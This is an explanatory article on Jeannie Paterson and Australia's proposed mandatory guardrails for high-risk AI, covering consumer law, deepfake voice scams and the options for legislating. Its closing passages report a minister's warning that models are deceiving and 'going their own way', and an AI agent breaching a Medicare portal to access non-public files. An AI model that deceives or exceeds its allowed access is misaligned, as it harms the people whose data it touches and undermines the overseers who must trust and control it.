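# Jeannie Paterson on Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

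## The two consultations and Paterson's part in them

Jeannie Marie Paterson is a professor of consumer protection and technology law at the University of Melbourne and the founding director of its Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. In 2024 the Australian government appointed her and eleven others to advise it on binding rules for artificial intelligence, which it called mandatory guardrails. The version it released for public consultation in September 2024 contained ten legal duties that would have applied to organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI, meaning AI whose likely harm is serious enough to bring it under the rules.

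Paterson came to the subject from contract and consumer law. According to FST Media's speaker biography, *Jeannie Marie Paterson*, Paterson wrote a contract law textbook with Andrew Robertson and has advised the Treasury, the Productivity Commission and ASIC, the corporate and financial regulator. COAT's *Professor Jeannie Paterson* lists more recent projects on generative AI in legal decision-making and on the legal responsibilities of firms that deploy chatbots and AI agents.

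### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The first consultation opened on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In *Submission*, a response for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, Floreani (2023) wrote that the consultation covered how the government could reduce the risks of AI through regulation, standards, principles and business practices. The department's numbered questions included how to define AI, where existing law left gaps, whether government agencies needed different rules from companies, and whether to ban some uses outright.

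The department also asked whether a risk-based approach, which sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and scales the duties to match, was the right one. The discussion paper had three tiers of risk: low, medium and high. One of the fuller answers came from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre spread across nine universities. In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) gave the approach qualified support. They doubted that three tiers were enough and noted that the suggested requirements left out data quality. Their main condition was liability, because they argued that a firm will take its risk assessment seriously only if it is liable for the harm it fails to prevent.

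iTnews reported that the first closing date was 26 July, though the ADM+S submission is dated 4 August. The law firm A&O Shearman put the total at more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals.

The government published an interim response in January 2024. It had concluded from the submissions that voluntary commitments by companies would not prevent harm. It adopted a risk-based approach that would leave low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, largely unimpeded. In *Mandatory safety guardrails foreshadowed for high-risk AI*, Mellis and Gordon (2024) listed critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification among the candidates for mandatory guardrails. They also noted that the government preferred to step in early in the life of an AI system, in line with Canada and the European Union. The government had not yet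 decided what the guardrails would contain. In a passage reproduced in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), it said its "immediate focus" would be choosing suitable safeguards and the best way to implement them. A temporary expert group would advise on this work.

On 5 September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It contained a test for high-risk AI, the ten guardrails, and three ways of putting them into law, ranging from amending existing statutes field by field to passing a standalone AI act. On the same day the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard so that businesses could begin practising. The public had four weeks to reply, until 4 October, and Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published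 submissions by 17 October. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, objected that such a short window favours well-funded technology companies over civil society. His comment is in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, which collected researchers' responses on the day of the release and just after it.

### The ten guardrails

All ten guardrails are preventive, so an organisation would have to meet them whether or not its system had harmed anyone. The department judged that existing Australian law, by contrast, focuses on harm that has already happened.

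Two of the guardrails concern how an organisation runs itself. It would have to publish an accountability process, with clear roles, staff training and a strategy for complying with the law (guardrail 1). It would also have to set up a risk management process that covers effects on people and communities as well as technical faults (guardrail 2).

The next three guardrails apply to the AI system. Guardrail 3 requires data to be lawfully obtained, secure and fit for purpose, with their sources disclosed. With it, the department filled the gap that Weatherall and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier. Guardrail 4 requires testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Guardrail 5 requires that people be able to understand the system, oversee it and intervene. The department conceded that a human cannot always watch a system in real time, and that trying to may make the system less reliable.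 In such cases the developer should design the system so that somebody can later review its decisions and reverse them.

Guardrail 6 would require organisations to tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system. Organisations would also have to use their best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable. Guardrail 7 would require them to have an internal process for people to complain or contest an outcome.

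The last three guardrails are meant to let others check compliance. Guardrail 8 would require developers and deployers to share information about data, models and risks with each other. Guardrail 9 would require them to keep records for regulators and assessors, and would require anyone training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government. A general-purpose model is one that people can use or adapt for many purposes, like the model behind a chatbot. Guardrail 10 would require a conformity assessment, which checks that the system complies with the other guardrails. The developer, an outside assessor or a public body would carry it out before the system goes on the market, periodically after that, and again after any significant change to the system.

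Developers, which design, build, train or adapt AI systems, have different duties from deployers, which use or supply those systems to provide a product or service. For example, a company might sell a facial recognition system to a chain of shops that wants to catch thieves. If this use counted as high-risk, guardrail 4 would require the company, as developer, to measure the system's accuracy before release, including its accuracy for different social groups, since a system that misidentifies one group more often than another can lead to discrimination. The chain, as deployer, would have to monitor the system in use, relying on information that the company must provide under guardrail 8, and watch for new risks. It would not have to repeat the company's tests, for which it probably lacks the training data and skill. If staff began stopping innocent customers because of false matches, the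 chain would have to report it, and the company would have to use such reports to monitor and refine the system. The developer of a general-purpose model would also have to do adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

This split follows the principle that each duty should go to whoever is best placed to carry it out. The department admitted that developers and deployers are hard to distinguish in practice, and asked how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer.

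Researchers who responded in September disagreed about how much the list would achieve. Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the University of Queensland thought the guardrails directly addressed past failures such as Robodebt, an automated government scheme whose targets had no proper process for challenging its results. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at Paterson's university, thought they were so general that companies would hire an auditor to tick them off on a spreadsheet and neglect the industry-specific work that would protect consumers. Both readings are possible because the paper specified what organisations must have in place but left most of the measurable standards for later.

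### The AI Expert Group

The government announced the group on 14 February 2024, twelve days after its first meeting. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* lists the twelve members. Half worked mainly on law and policy: Paterson; Kimberlee Weatherall, who had led the ADM+S submission; Nicolas Suzor, also of ADM+S; Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney; Angus Lang, a barrister specialising in intellectual property; and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The others were Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO; the AI researchers Simon Lucey and Toby Walsh; Peta Wyeth, who studied how people interact with computers; Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, which works on the ethics of AI systems; and Aurélie Jacquet, chair of the national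 committee on AI standards.

Their task was narrow. Under the terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency quoted, they were to advise the department on work "to develop options for mandatory guardrails" in high-risk settings. The government had already decided in January that voluntary measures were insufficient, so the group mostly had to advise on how to design binding ones.

Accounts of the group's influence differ. ADM+S wrote in a news item of 6 September, *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), that the group "led the development of this proposal", but the item opens by describing a paper that the department developed with the group's assistance. The Gradient Institute wrote in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024) that the paper was "developed in consultation with" the group.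 Both organisations had people among the group's twelve members and some reason to present their part generously.

The government's wording is closer to the Gradient Institute's. A government press release, which Scimex reprinted, said the group's work "informed" the paper. In the paper, the department described the group as a body set up to provide advice, and listed that advice as one source alongside earlier consultations, continuing talks with industry, academia and civil society, and discussions across government. "Led" is therefore too strong, because the group's twelve members gave advice and the department wrote the paper. The department combined their advice with its other sources, so nobody can trace a particular guardrail to a particular member.

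The dates also support this, though less strongly. The group's term was due to end on 30 June 2024, more than two months before the paper came out. However, Paterson's FST Media biography for an event on 6 November lists Paterson as a current member, so either the term ran longer than planned or the biography was out of date.

### Paterson's own statements

Paterson is not known to have made a submission to either consultation. The most likely place to find Paterson's name would be the submissions from ADM+S, which described Paterson in February 2024 as a "centre affiliate". The 2023 submission lists Weatherall as lead author and 27 contributing authors, but not Paterson. It also warns against assuming that "every member of the Centre subscribes to every comment or recommendation", so even being listed as an author would have been weak evidence of Paterson's view on any single point.

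Paterson's part in the 2024 consultation is less clear. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) argued for an AI act and a central AI body. The paper is probably the successor to the 2023 ADM+S submission, since six of its thirteen listed authors had also contributed to that one. Paterson is not listed, but this is weak evidence that she did not contribute, because the list comes from the catalogue of the Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online policy library. That catalogue credits the 2023 submission to Bednarz, Bello y Villarino and colleagues and omits Weatherall, who led it.

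Two talks come closer to the subject. At the University of Oslo in November 2021, a year and a half before the first consultation, Paterson spoke about Australia's reliance on ethics codes, privacy law and broad, principles-based statutes. In the abstract, the University of Oslo's *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson*, Paterson saw "a complementary and important role" for measures like those in the European Union's draft AI Act, which focus on risk and apply before harm occurs, and suggested closer scrutiny of AI products for the home. Paterson thus favoured preventive rules alongside existing law, but was not commenting on the ten guardrails, which did not yet exist.

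Paterson (2024) gave the other talk, *Regulating Generative AI*, for Open Access Week 2024, after the proposals paper was released. The talk presented new developments in the field and included a slide showing the paper's cover, but the text of the slides contains no assessment of the paper.

Paterson has written about AI for general readers since at least August 2019, when Open Forum published an article headed "Should we work with AI – or kill it?" When the proposals paper was released, Scimex collected comments from 26 experts, but Paterson was not among them. ADM+S quoted Weatherall instead. It is unconfirmed whether Paterson gave evidence to a separate Australian Senate inquiry into AI (2024).

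Members of the group were evidently free to speak for themselves. Walsh told Scimex that he welcomed the guardrails but worried about how long they would take to arrive, and he declared his membership as an interest. Weatherall said she was "really pleased" to see the paper out. Santow co-signed the Human Technology Institute's submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which was lodged on the closing day. Little can be inferred from the lack of a comparable statement from Paterson, since there are many possible reasons for it, including that no journalist may have asked her.

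Membership alone is weak evidence of a person's views. Somebody who agrees to help design mandatory guardrails probably does not think the whole idea is misconceived, although a sceptic might also join to keep the rules narrow. Membership also shows which expertise the government wanted. The department was free to ignore the advice it received, and the published paper contained options and questions about them. Agreeing with every page would not have committed a member to either amending existing laws or passing a new act, because the department had left that choice open.

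## Paterson on what consumer law can and cannot do about AI

Paterson's views on the law that already applies to AI are easier to establish, because she has published on it. In *Consumer protection law and AI*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, Paterson and Maker (2024) noted that consumers encounter AI both when businesses use it in dealing with them and when they buy and use AI products themselves. They argued that, in general, consumer protection law has reason to respond more strongly when a dealing carries significant risk and the consumer is vulnerable in some relevant way. They found both conditions in present and predicted uses of AI, and concluded that consumer law is probably flexible enough to adapt but needs recalibrating.

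Both parts of that conclusion can be true, because a broadly worded rule can cover a new product without amendment and still be hard to use against it if a definition fits badly or the seller holds all the evidence. The chapter's abstract does not name the provisions that need work, but the Treasury has gone through them one by one. The next part gives the Treasury's assessments, not Paterson's.

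### What the law requires of a seller of AI

The Australian Consumer Law is a single national law that covers every industry. It is technology-neutral, meaning it regulates what businesses do whatever technology they use. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* set out the law's main protections in its discussion paper (2024) and assessed how well they apply to AI in its final report (2025).

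The broadest rule, in section 18, prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A business can break it even if it acted honestly and reasonably. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the shop has probably misled its customer even if nobody there knew. Air Canada had to give a passenger a partial refund after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement travel policy. British law gives traders a defence if they took all reasonable precautions, but Australian law does not. Some of those consulted thought this was harsh on small firms that buy AI off the shelf, because some systems readily make things up. The Treasury replied that businesses must make sure their technology is fit for the job.

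Silence can also mislead, but only about something a customer could reasonably expect to be told. A chatbot that recommends appliances from a shop's own range does not have to mention a cheaper one elsewhere, unless the shop has let customers believe that the chatbot compares prices across all sellers.

The rules on unfair terms apply to standard form contracts, which customers must accept or reject as written. A term is void if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, goes further than the business reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, and would cause detriment to the customer. An AI company that disclaims all responsibility for its outputs in the small print may therefore have the disclaimer declared void and face a penalty. But courts assess each term individually, and no clause about AI is automatically unfair.

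Businesses cannot contract out of the consumer guarantees. These require goods to be of acceptable quality and fit for any purpose the buyer disclosed, and suppliers of services to use due care and skill. They also cover most business purchases under $100,000. The Treasury gave the example of a small firm that pays $1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot misleads the firm's customers, the firm is liable to them, but it can seek a remedy from the supplier if the malfunction made the chatbot unfit for its purpose. The main weakness is that goods and services carry different guarantees, and the law treats each transaction as one or the other. Software counts as goods, but many AI products combine software, a device and an online service, and the Treasury accepted that many buyers and sellers cannot classify them.

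Product safety law makes manufacturers liable for injury caused by goods that are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist at the time of supply. This defence is less well suited to a smart fridge than to an ordinary one, because the maker of a smart fridge can introduce a defect years later through a software update. Product safety law also lets the responsible minister prevent harm by recalling dangerous goods and setting mandatory standards for design and testing before sale. One submission proposed turning the Voluntary AI Safety Standard into such a standard, but the Treasury found no evidence to justify one yet.

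How much a consumer has to prove depends on the remedy. Suppose an AI-enabled vacuum cleaner fails to turn and damages furniture. Its owner can get at least a repair by showing that it malfunctioned, without knowing why. To win compensation from the manufacturer for a safety defect, the owner must prove that the defect caused the loss, which is difficult when the cause lies inside an opaque model and the company regards the details as commercially valuable. Consumers already struggle to resolve problems with simpler products. In a 2023 survey that the Treasury quoted, 31% of those who had recently acted on a problem with a purchase had not yet resolved it.

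### Misleading AI

Paterson researches these problems under the name "misleading AI". On a Melbourne Law School page about her research, she applied the term to both deepfakes (realistic imitations of real people's faces or voices) and the "over-promoting" of what AI tools can do.

Consumer law handles overpromoted tools better, because a seller who makes a claim about a product needs reasonable grounds for it. Paterson's *Misleading AI*, published in a journal of the Loyola University Chicago School of Law, covers tools that help people decide what to buy, such as comparison sites, voice assistants and chatbots. She argued that broad bans on misleading conduct are adequate for these tools in principle, but that breaches are hard to detect in practice. Regulators have no single advertisement to examine when a tool adapts over time and answers each user differently. Paterson therefore considered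 whether transparency requirements, borrowed from frameworks for ethical AI, could supplement consumer law.

A regulator with money and investigators can detect when an algorithm misleads consumers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) won penalties in 2022 against Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose algorithm had produced misleading results. A traveller looking at one search page would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

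Paterson (2024), in *AI Deepfakes on the Web*, observed that harmful deepfakes are mostly made by fraudsters who care little for ethics and whom the law cannot reach. In AusDoc's *Can doctors do anything about the deepfake medical misinformation threat?*, she commented that doctors imitated in deepfakes have some legal recourse, but that it can be complicated and frustrating. The article described a deepfake of Jonathan Shaw, an endocrinologist, in which he appeared to call doctors "idiots" for prescribing a standard diabetes drug. Shaw struggled to get Facebook to remove the video until his institute pointed out that it breached copyright.

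### A scam with a cloned voice

In the "Hey Mum" scam, a fraudster sends a text message pretending to be the victim's child. Westpac's *The next scam won’t look like a scam* (2026) warned that the same trick is moving to voice calls. Suppose a scammer uses a commercial AI tool to clone a son's voice from videos on social media, then phones his mother in that voice to say he has had an accident and needs $9,000 at once. She transfers the money, and by the time she reaches her real son, the scammer has vanished.

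In *So, you've been scammed by a deepfake. What can you do?*, Paterson (2024) named four parties a victim might pursue: the fraudster, the social media platform that hosted the fake, the bank that paid out, and the provider of the AI tool. She concluded that once the fraudster disappears, it is unclear whether the victim has a claim against any of the others.

The scammer is plainly liable for fraud but may be hard to find. Consumer law may add little here. The law firm Gadens notes that it covers deepfakes only in certain commercial contexts, and a son's faked plea for help does not look like trade or commerce. Consumer law is better suited to advertisements in which a fake celebrity promotes a cryptocurrency. Lim (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI, Synthetic Content and Fraud*, an issues paper that Paterson helped to edit, thought the existing rules on misleading conduct and false endorsements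 could deal with such advertisements.

Paterson was definite that providers have no legal obligation to make their tools unusable for fraud, because the law recognises "no duty of care to the world at large" to prevent a fraud by someone else. The consumer law provisions seem to lead to the same result, although she did not go through them in the article. A provider that described its tool honestly has not misled anyone. The consumer guarantees protect the provider's customer, who in this case is the scammer, and the tool did not malfunction, since it copied a voice as advertised.

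Platforms often present themselves as mere conduits for other people's content. American law explicitly shields them from this kind of liability, but Australian law does not. When Paterson wrote, the ACCC was suing Meta, Facebook's owner, over cryptocurrency scam advertisements. It argued that Meta was directly liable if it targeted the advertisements at likely victims, and liable as an accessory for failing to remove them promptly once notified. A win on either argument would hardly help the woman in the example, because the platform hosted genuine videos of her son and the fake reached her by telephone.

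The remaining possible defendant is the bank, which followed its customer's instructions. Paterson cited a UK Supreme Court decision, likely to be influential in Australia, which suggests that a bank need not refuse a customer's instruction even if it suspects the recipient of fraud. The bank may have to act promptly once the scam comes to light, so the woman's best claim would arise if she rang the bank quickly and it was slow to respond. At the time, Britain was introducing compulsory reimbursement for some victims, while Australia had only proposals. The University of Melbourne's list of Paterson's publications, *Prof Jeannie Paterson*, includes her 2025 article on compensation models for such scams.

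Australia has since adopted a Scams Prevention Framework, which, according to the Australian Treasury, requires banks, telecommunications companies and certain digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, respond to and report scams. The bill, as Lim described it in November 2024, provided for a mandatory code for each sector, penalties enforced by the ACCC, and a single external body to handle victims' complaints. The framework improves the woman's position against her bank and also covers the telephone company that carried the call, which was not among Paterson's four targets. Neither the Treasury nor Lim mentions providers of AI tools in these accounts, so the gap Paterson identified there appears to remain.

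A preventive duty could fill this gap. Paterson pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, which would make providers design their tools so that others can detect fake content, perhaps through a digital watermark. Guardrail 6 contained a similar duty. She also mentioned digital identity checks and limits on what users can ask a tool to produce. In the example, a watermark could help a mother listening to her son's cloned voice only if her phone or the telephone company checked for it during the call. An identity check on people who clone voices would apply before the call and make a scammer easier to trace. With a preventive duty, a regulator could also penalise a provider for leaving out the safeguard without proving that the omission caused anybody's loss, though the woman would still need some other rule to get her $9,000 back.

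Paterson accepted much of the objection that scammers will remove the watermark or switch to a tool without one. She called the contest "a cat and mouse game" in which no one response is likely to be entirely effective, but argued that slowing down fakes and frauds still reduces harm. That is a good answer to anyone who would reject a safeguard merely because it is imperfect, but it does not show that the benefit outweighs the burden on honest users and developers. That depends largely on how many scammers would switch, and Paterson gave no estimate.

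### Liability for AI services and undue influence

Paterson's 2026 work concerns the firms that supply and deploy AI, which are easier to find. Melbourne Law School's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* (2026) summarises her 7 May lecture on mistakes by AI systems that provide information within a firm or to its customers. She focused on the "upstream" contracts between businesses. If an insurer's AI agent gives customers the wrong advice, for example, the insurer may have to compensate them and will then want to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. Paterson set out to show that ordinary contract law can deal with such claims, despite some people's concern that the peculiar features of AI will defeat them. She also examined how far a supplier can limit its liability by contract when the risk of error is inherent in the AI it sells.

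The last part of the lecture was about how government guidance influences firms' liability. The subtitle of Paterson's 2026 book chapter, *Liability and Limitation for AI Services*, also refers to "soft law standards", meaning guidance that nobody is legally bound to follow. A judge deciding whether a supplier used due care and skill might compare its conduct with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which would give the standard some legal effect even if Parliament had passed no guardrails.

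In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) examined a different kind of harm. Undue influence is a doctrine of equity, the body of judge-made law that tempers strict legal rights. Courts can use it to undo a transaction when one person has exploited influence over another, as when an elderly man signs his house over to a trusted adviser. They have generally applied it between humans. An AI assistant can use large amounts of data to personalise its advice, but it is not sentient, and it pursues purposes that humans have defined. If a companion app persuades a lonely user to keep paying, a court would have to decide whose influence led the user to pay.

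The doctrine could matter where the ban on misleading conduct is weakest. Some respondents to the Treasury pointed out that misleading conduct is easier to establish when a business gets a fact wrong than when it influences a customer's judgement through subtle, personalised persuasion. An assistant might steer its user towards a bad decision without stating anything false.

### What the Treasury concluded

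The Treasury's review of AI and consumer law opened on 15 October 2024, eleven days after the consultation on the guardrails closed, and took submissions for four weeks. Paterson is not known to have made one. According to the Australian Treasury's consultation page (2024), the submissions were published on 3 October 2025.

The final report found that the law was "generally well adapted" to AI and that its remedies were broad enough. It suggested amending the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer" to deal more clearly with digital products, and adjusting the time-of-supply defence for manufacturers that keep control of their software after sale. It found no need for new ACCC powers. It also declined to follow a European proposal under which courts would sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's failure, citing too little evidence that Australia needed this. In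 the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government promised to consult the states and territories about "a handful of minor changes" and to make them "when appropriate".

The Treasury and Paterson and Maker agree on flexibility, but it is doubtful that the Treasury's amendments amount to the recalibration Paterson and Maker wanted. They argued for a stronger response on the basis of risk and vulnerability, whereas the amendments tidy up definitions and a defence. A planned ban on unfair trading practices, including manipulative online design, comes closer, but the government was pursuing it separately and for all products. The review also dealt mainly with people who acquire AI-enabled goods and services. The woman who took the call from her "son" had not acquired any, and the review excluded the consumer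 protection rules for financial services, which might apply to her bank.

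## One AI act or reform of existing laws

The Treasury's review covered one law, but the ten guardrails would affect many others, from medical device rules to privacy law. In its September 2024 proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three ways to legislate the guardrails. The domain-specific approach would write them into existing laws, one field at a time. The framework approach would define them in one new law and amend existing laws to apply them. A standalone AI act would impose them directly across the economy.

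### Who would enforce the guardrails

Suppose a company builds two products on the same AI model. One reads medical scans, and the other decides from CVs which job applicants are suitable, a use the department regarded as high-risk.

Under the domain-specific approach, existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with the powers they already have. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices before they go on sale, so it could add the guardrails to its requirements for the scan reader. Nobody vets recruitment software before it goes on sale, and the department conceded that this option could introduce pre-release duties only where existing law already allows them. Businesses and regulators know the existing laws, a firm in one field would avoid duplicate rules, and the government could learn as it goes. But agencies might define AI differently or delay the work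 for lack of money or expertise, and some changes would need separate bills.

The framework approach would give both products the same definitions and guardrails, but these would have no force until another law referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with existing penalties. If Parliament amended the medical device rules but not employment law, the guardrails would not apply to the CV tool. Even an amended employment law might bind only the employer, because many Australian laws place duties on deployers and not on developers.

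Under a standalone AI act, a new regulator, or an existing one with wider powers, could enforce the guardrails against both the employer and the developer of the CV tool. The TGA could keep responsibility for the scan reader, since the department, following a Canadian bill, proposed exempting fields where existing law already met the standard. Setting up the regulator would take time and money, and badly drafted exemptions could create duplicate duties.

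The department did not choose between the three approaches, but it warned that the domain-specific approach would probably worsen existing gaps and that full preventive coverage might require parts of the other two.

### Can amendment close the gaps?

In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, proposed starting with existing law. A government would first ask whether existing rules and regulators deal with a risk adequately. If they do not, it would clarify or amend the rules and give regulators the money and training to enforce them. It would consider new regulation only if that failed, and adopt it only if the benefits exceeded the costs. The commission concluded that this approach rules out a standalone AI act.

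The commission's main argument was that existing laws offer more certainty because courts have already tested them. Businesses would have to wait for judges to interpret a new act, and a ruling about AI in competition law might not apply to health care. The commission also expected laws about a particular technology to become obsolete quickly, whereas a law against a harmful outcome still applies when the technology changes.

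The sequence's last step allows new regulation, though, so it excludes an AI act only if amendments are judged to be enough. Parliament could close any gap by amending a statute, but it may be hard to find a suitable one. Consumer law offers little to an applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects, because the applicant has bought nothing. Discrimination law helps if the tool's errors follow race, sex or another protected attribute, but not if the tool is simply bad at reading CVs. Parliament would also need to find a statute for a duty on the developer to test the tool before release. If it added that duty to an existing statute for every field at once, it would have passed much of an AI act.

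The commission's own principle that parties should be accountable for risks they can manage also supports a duty on developers. The commission noted that users have little control over the quality of the technology.

In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the consumer group CHOICE argued for the standalone act. It said that without one, some harmful uses would not be covered by the law of any field, especially as new businesses appear that don't clearly belong to one. It also expected consumers to be confused about which law to rely on. It cited the acts that regulate medicines, aviation, insurance and gene technology as precedents. The gene technology act is the closest parallel, since it regulates a technology, while the others cover an industry or a class of products.

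CHOICE supported its case with a survey of 1,058 households from early 2024, in which 78% agreed that businesses should have to ensure an AI system is fair and safe before releasing it. The survey is good evidence that the public wants checks before release, but it does not show that people prefer one act to several amended ones. As well as an AI act, CHOICE asked for a general safety provision and a ban on unfair trading in the Australian Consumer Law, and for stronger privacy law.

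In their ADM+S submission, Angus and colleagues answered the worry about obsolescence. They proposed putting only the foundations in an AI act and leaving the details, including what counts as high-risk, to disallowable instruments. These are binding rules that a minister can change without a new act, although either house of Parliament can strike them down. The law could then keep up with the technology, but businesses would get less of the certainty that the Productivity Commission wanted for them.

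### Can many regulators act consistently?

The department feared that some regulators would not make AI a priority. The Productivity Commission replied that governments can control this and should fund regulators properly before resorting to new legislation.

Up to 2024, regulators had made uneven progress in applying existing laws to AI. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, asked for changes to an industry code for search engines to cover generative AI, registered the new version in September 2023 and could enforce it from March 2024. The TGA issued guidance on medical software that includes language models. The department found that many other regulators were still working out how their laws applied. The search engine code was limited to the most seriously harmful illegal material, such as child abuse images, and was made under an act that provided for such codes, so a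 regulator with a broad remit and no comparable power could not be expected to move as fast.

A standalone act would still require regulators to coordinate, because they would have to agree on the carve-outs. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the EU's AI Act overlapped so much with EU data protection law that businesses could face complex and duplicated requirements, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on AI.

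A standalone act has the advantage of making somebody responsible when no other regulator is. CHOICE wanted an AI Commissioner with power to make rules and use civil and criminal penalties. It also wanted a digital ombudsman to take complaints and pass them to the right body. The ombudsman could work under any of the three options and would reduce some of the confusion that CHOICE criticised in the other two.

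Witnesses to the Senate committee disagreed. The Human Rights Law Centre recommended a model like the EU's, largely for its transparency duties, but others, including the broadcaster SBS, questioned that model. The committee's majority recommended a standalone act in the final report of November 2024.

### Using the guardrails in court

The Human Technology Institute thought either the framework approach or a standalone act could work if carefully drafted. It took no position on how much of Australia's law should be specific to AI. It said more about what should happen when somebody breaches a guardrail.

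The institute proposed requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to comply with the guardrails, with a regulator to oversee them. Whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI would be presumed liable for its effects unless they proved otherwise. The institute also wanted a "piggy-back" clause, modelled on one in Victoria's human rights charter, which would let people who already have a legal claim use a breach of the guardrails to support it.

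The institute gave the example of a bank that refuses credit to a small company because of an AI credit-scoring tool. The tool is accurate for large companies but often wrong about small ones, and nobody has tested it rigorously. The company sues the bank for failing to use the care and skill of a prudent banker. With the clause, the company could point out that guardrail 4 required testing, rather than having to persuade the court that a prudent banker would have tested the tool on small businesses.

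The clause would connect preventive duties to compensation without creating a new right to sue, so it would not help people who don't already have a claim. For example, the mother deceived by a cloned voice would probably still have no claim against the provider of the AI tool.

A year later the Human Technology Institute set out its preferred mix of laws in *AI, productivity and regulatory certainty*, a paper with the e61 Institute, an economic research body. The University of Technology Sydney's *Australia needs regulatory certainty for artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the alternatives the two institutes considered: allowing companies to "let it rip", controlling AI tightly, or preferring technology-neutral law. They chose technology-neutral law and would depart from it only where there is "a strong case for doing so". This does not contradict the 2024 submission, which assumed that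 the government had decided to legislate and suggested how to do it well. The institutes also said success depends on consistent interpretation and well-resourced regulators, so their approach requires funding, as the Productivity Commission's does.

### Paterson and networked regulation

Paterson is not known to have said which of the three options she prefers. If she has, the most likely place is her 2025 chapter *Regulating Generative AI in Australia*. Her short book *AI Mental Health Support and the Case for Distributed Networked Regulation* (2026) gives the clearest indication of her thinking about one law or several.

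The book is about chatbots that people use for mental health support. Some chatbots are designed for therapy, but a growing number of people use AI companions or general-purpose chatbots instead, and reports have linked these to cases of self-harm. According to the publisher's description, Paterson considers "distributed regulatory networks" as a response, an approach that "abandons any pretence of a single body of law" dealing with the problem effectively and acceptably.

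"Distributed" therefore means that several bodies of law each cover part of the problem. Suppose a companion app encourages a depressed user to harm himself. If the company promoted the app as a treatment, medical device rules may apply. If it exaggerated what the app could do, it may have breached consumer law. Privacy law governs what the company does with the user's conversations, and online safety law may cover some of what the app produces. The company might fall outside any one of these laws by changing how it describes its product. "Networked" suggests that the regulators would also work together, for example by passing complaints that fall outside one law to the regulator responsible for another.

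Paterson's idea is compatible with an AI act, provided that the act does not try to replace all other regulation. The department's version would have left the TGA and other regulators in place, and an AI regulator could have joined their network. The framework approach fits her idea at least as well.

The book covers one sensitive field where several regulators already have a role, and Paterson might take a different view of recruitment software or general-purpose models. The Oslo talk and the article on deepfake scams show her earlier interest in preventive rules, and that interest is hard to reconcile with leaving the law as it is. But all three options would have added preventive duties, so her interest in them does not show which option she would prefer.

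### From the National AI Plan to a safety regulator

The government released its National AI Plan in December 2025. The law firm HSF Kramer said the plan built on existing legal frameworks and avoided standalone AI legislation. Another firm, Piper Alderman, wrote in *Australia now has a National AI Plan* that the government had "officially abandoned" the mandatory guardrails and would strengthen and clarify technology-neutral laws. Abandoning the guardrails went further than choosing the domain-specific approach, which would have written them into existing laws.

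The industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented the decision as pragmatic. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks*, a commentary on his launch speech, called the decision "a structural gamble" because he had not explained how old laws would handle risks that cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security. The government formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026). This was more than a year after the committee's final report and about four months after the plan had rejected a standalone act.

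By July 2026 ministers sounded more worried. The assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and described the new AI Safety Institute as a national testing capability. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had served on the AI Expert Group with Paterson, welcomed the change of tone but wanted more ambition (Weatherall 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also set out the government's AI plans that month (Middleton 2026, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*).

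In June an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

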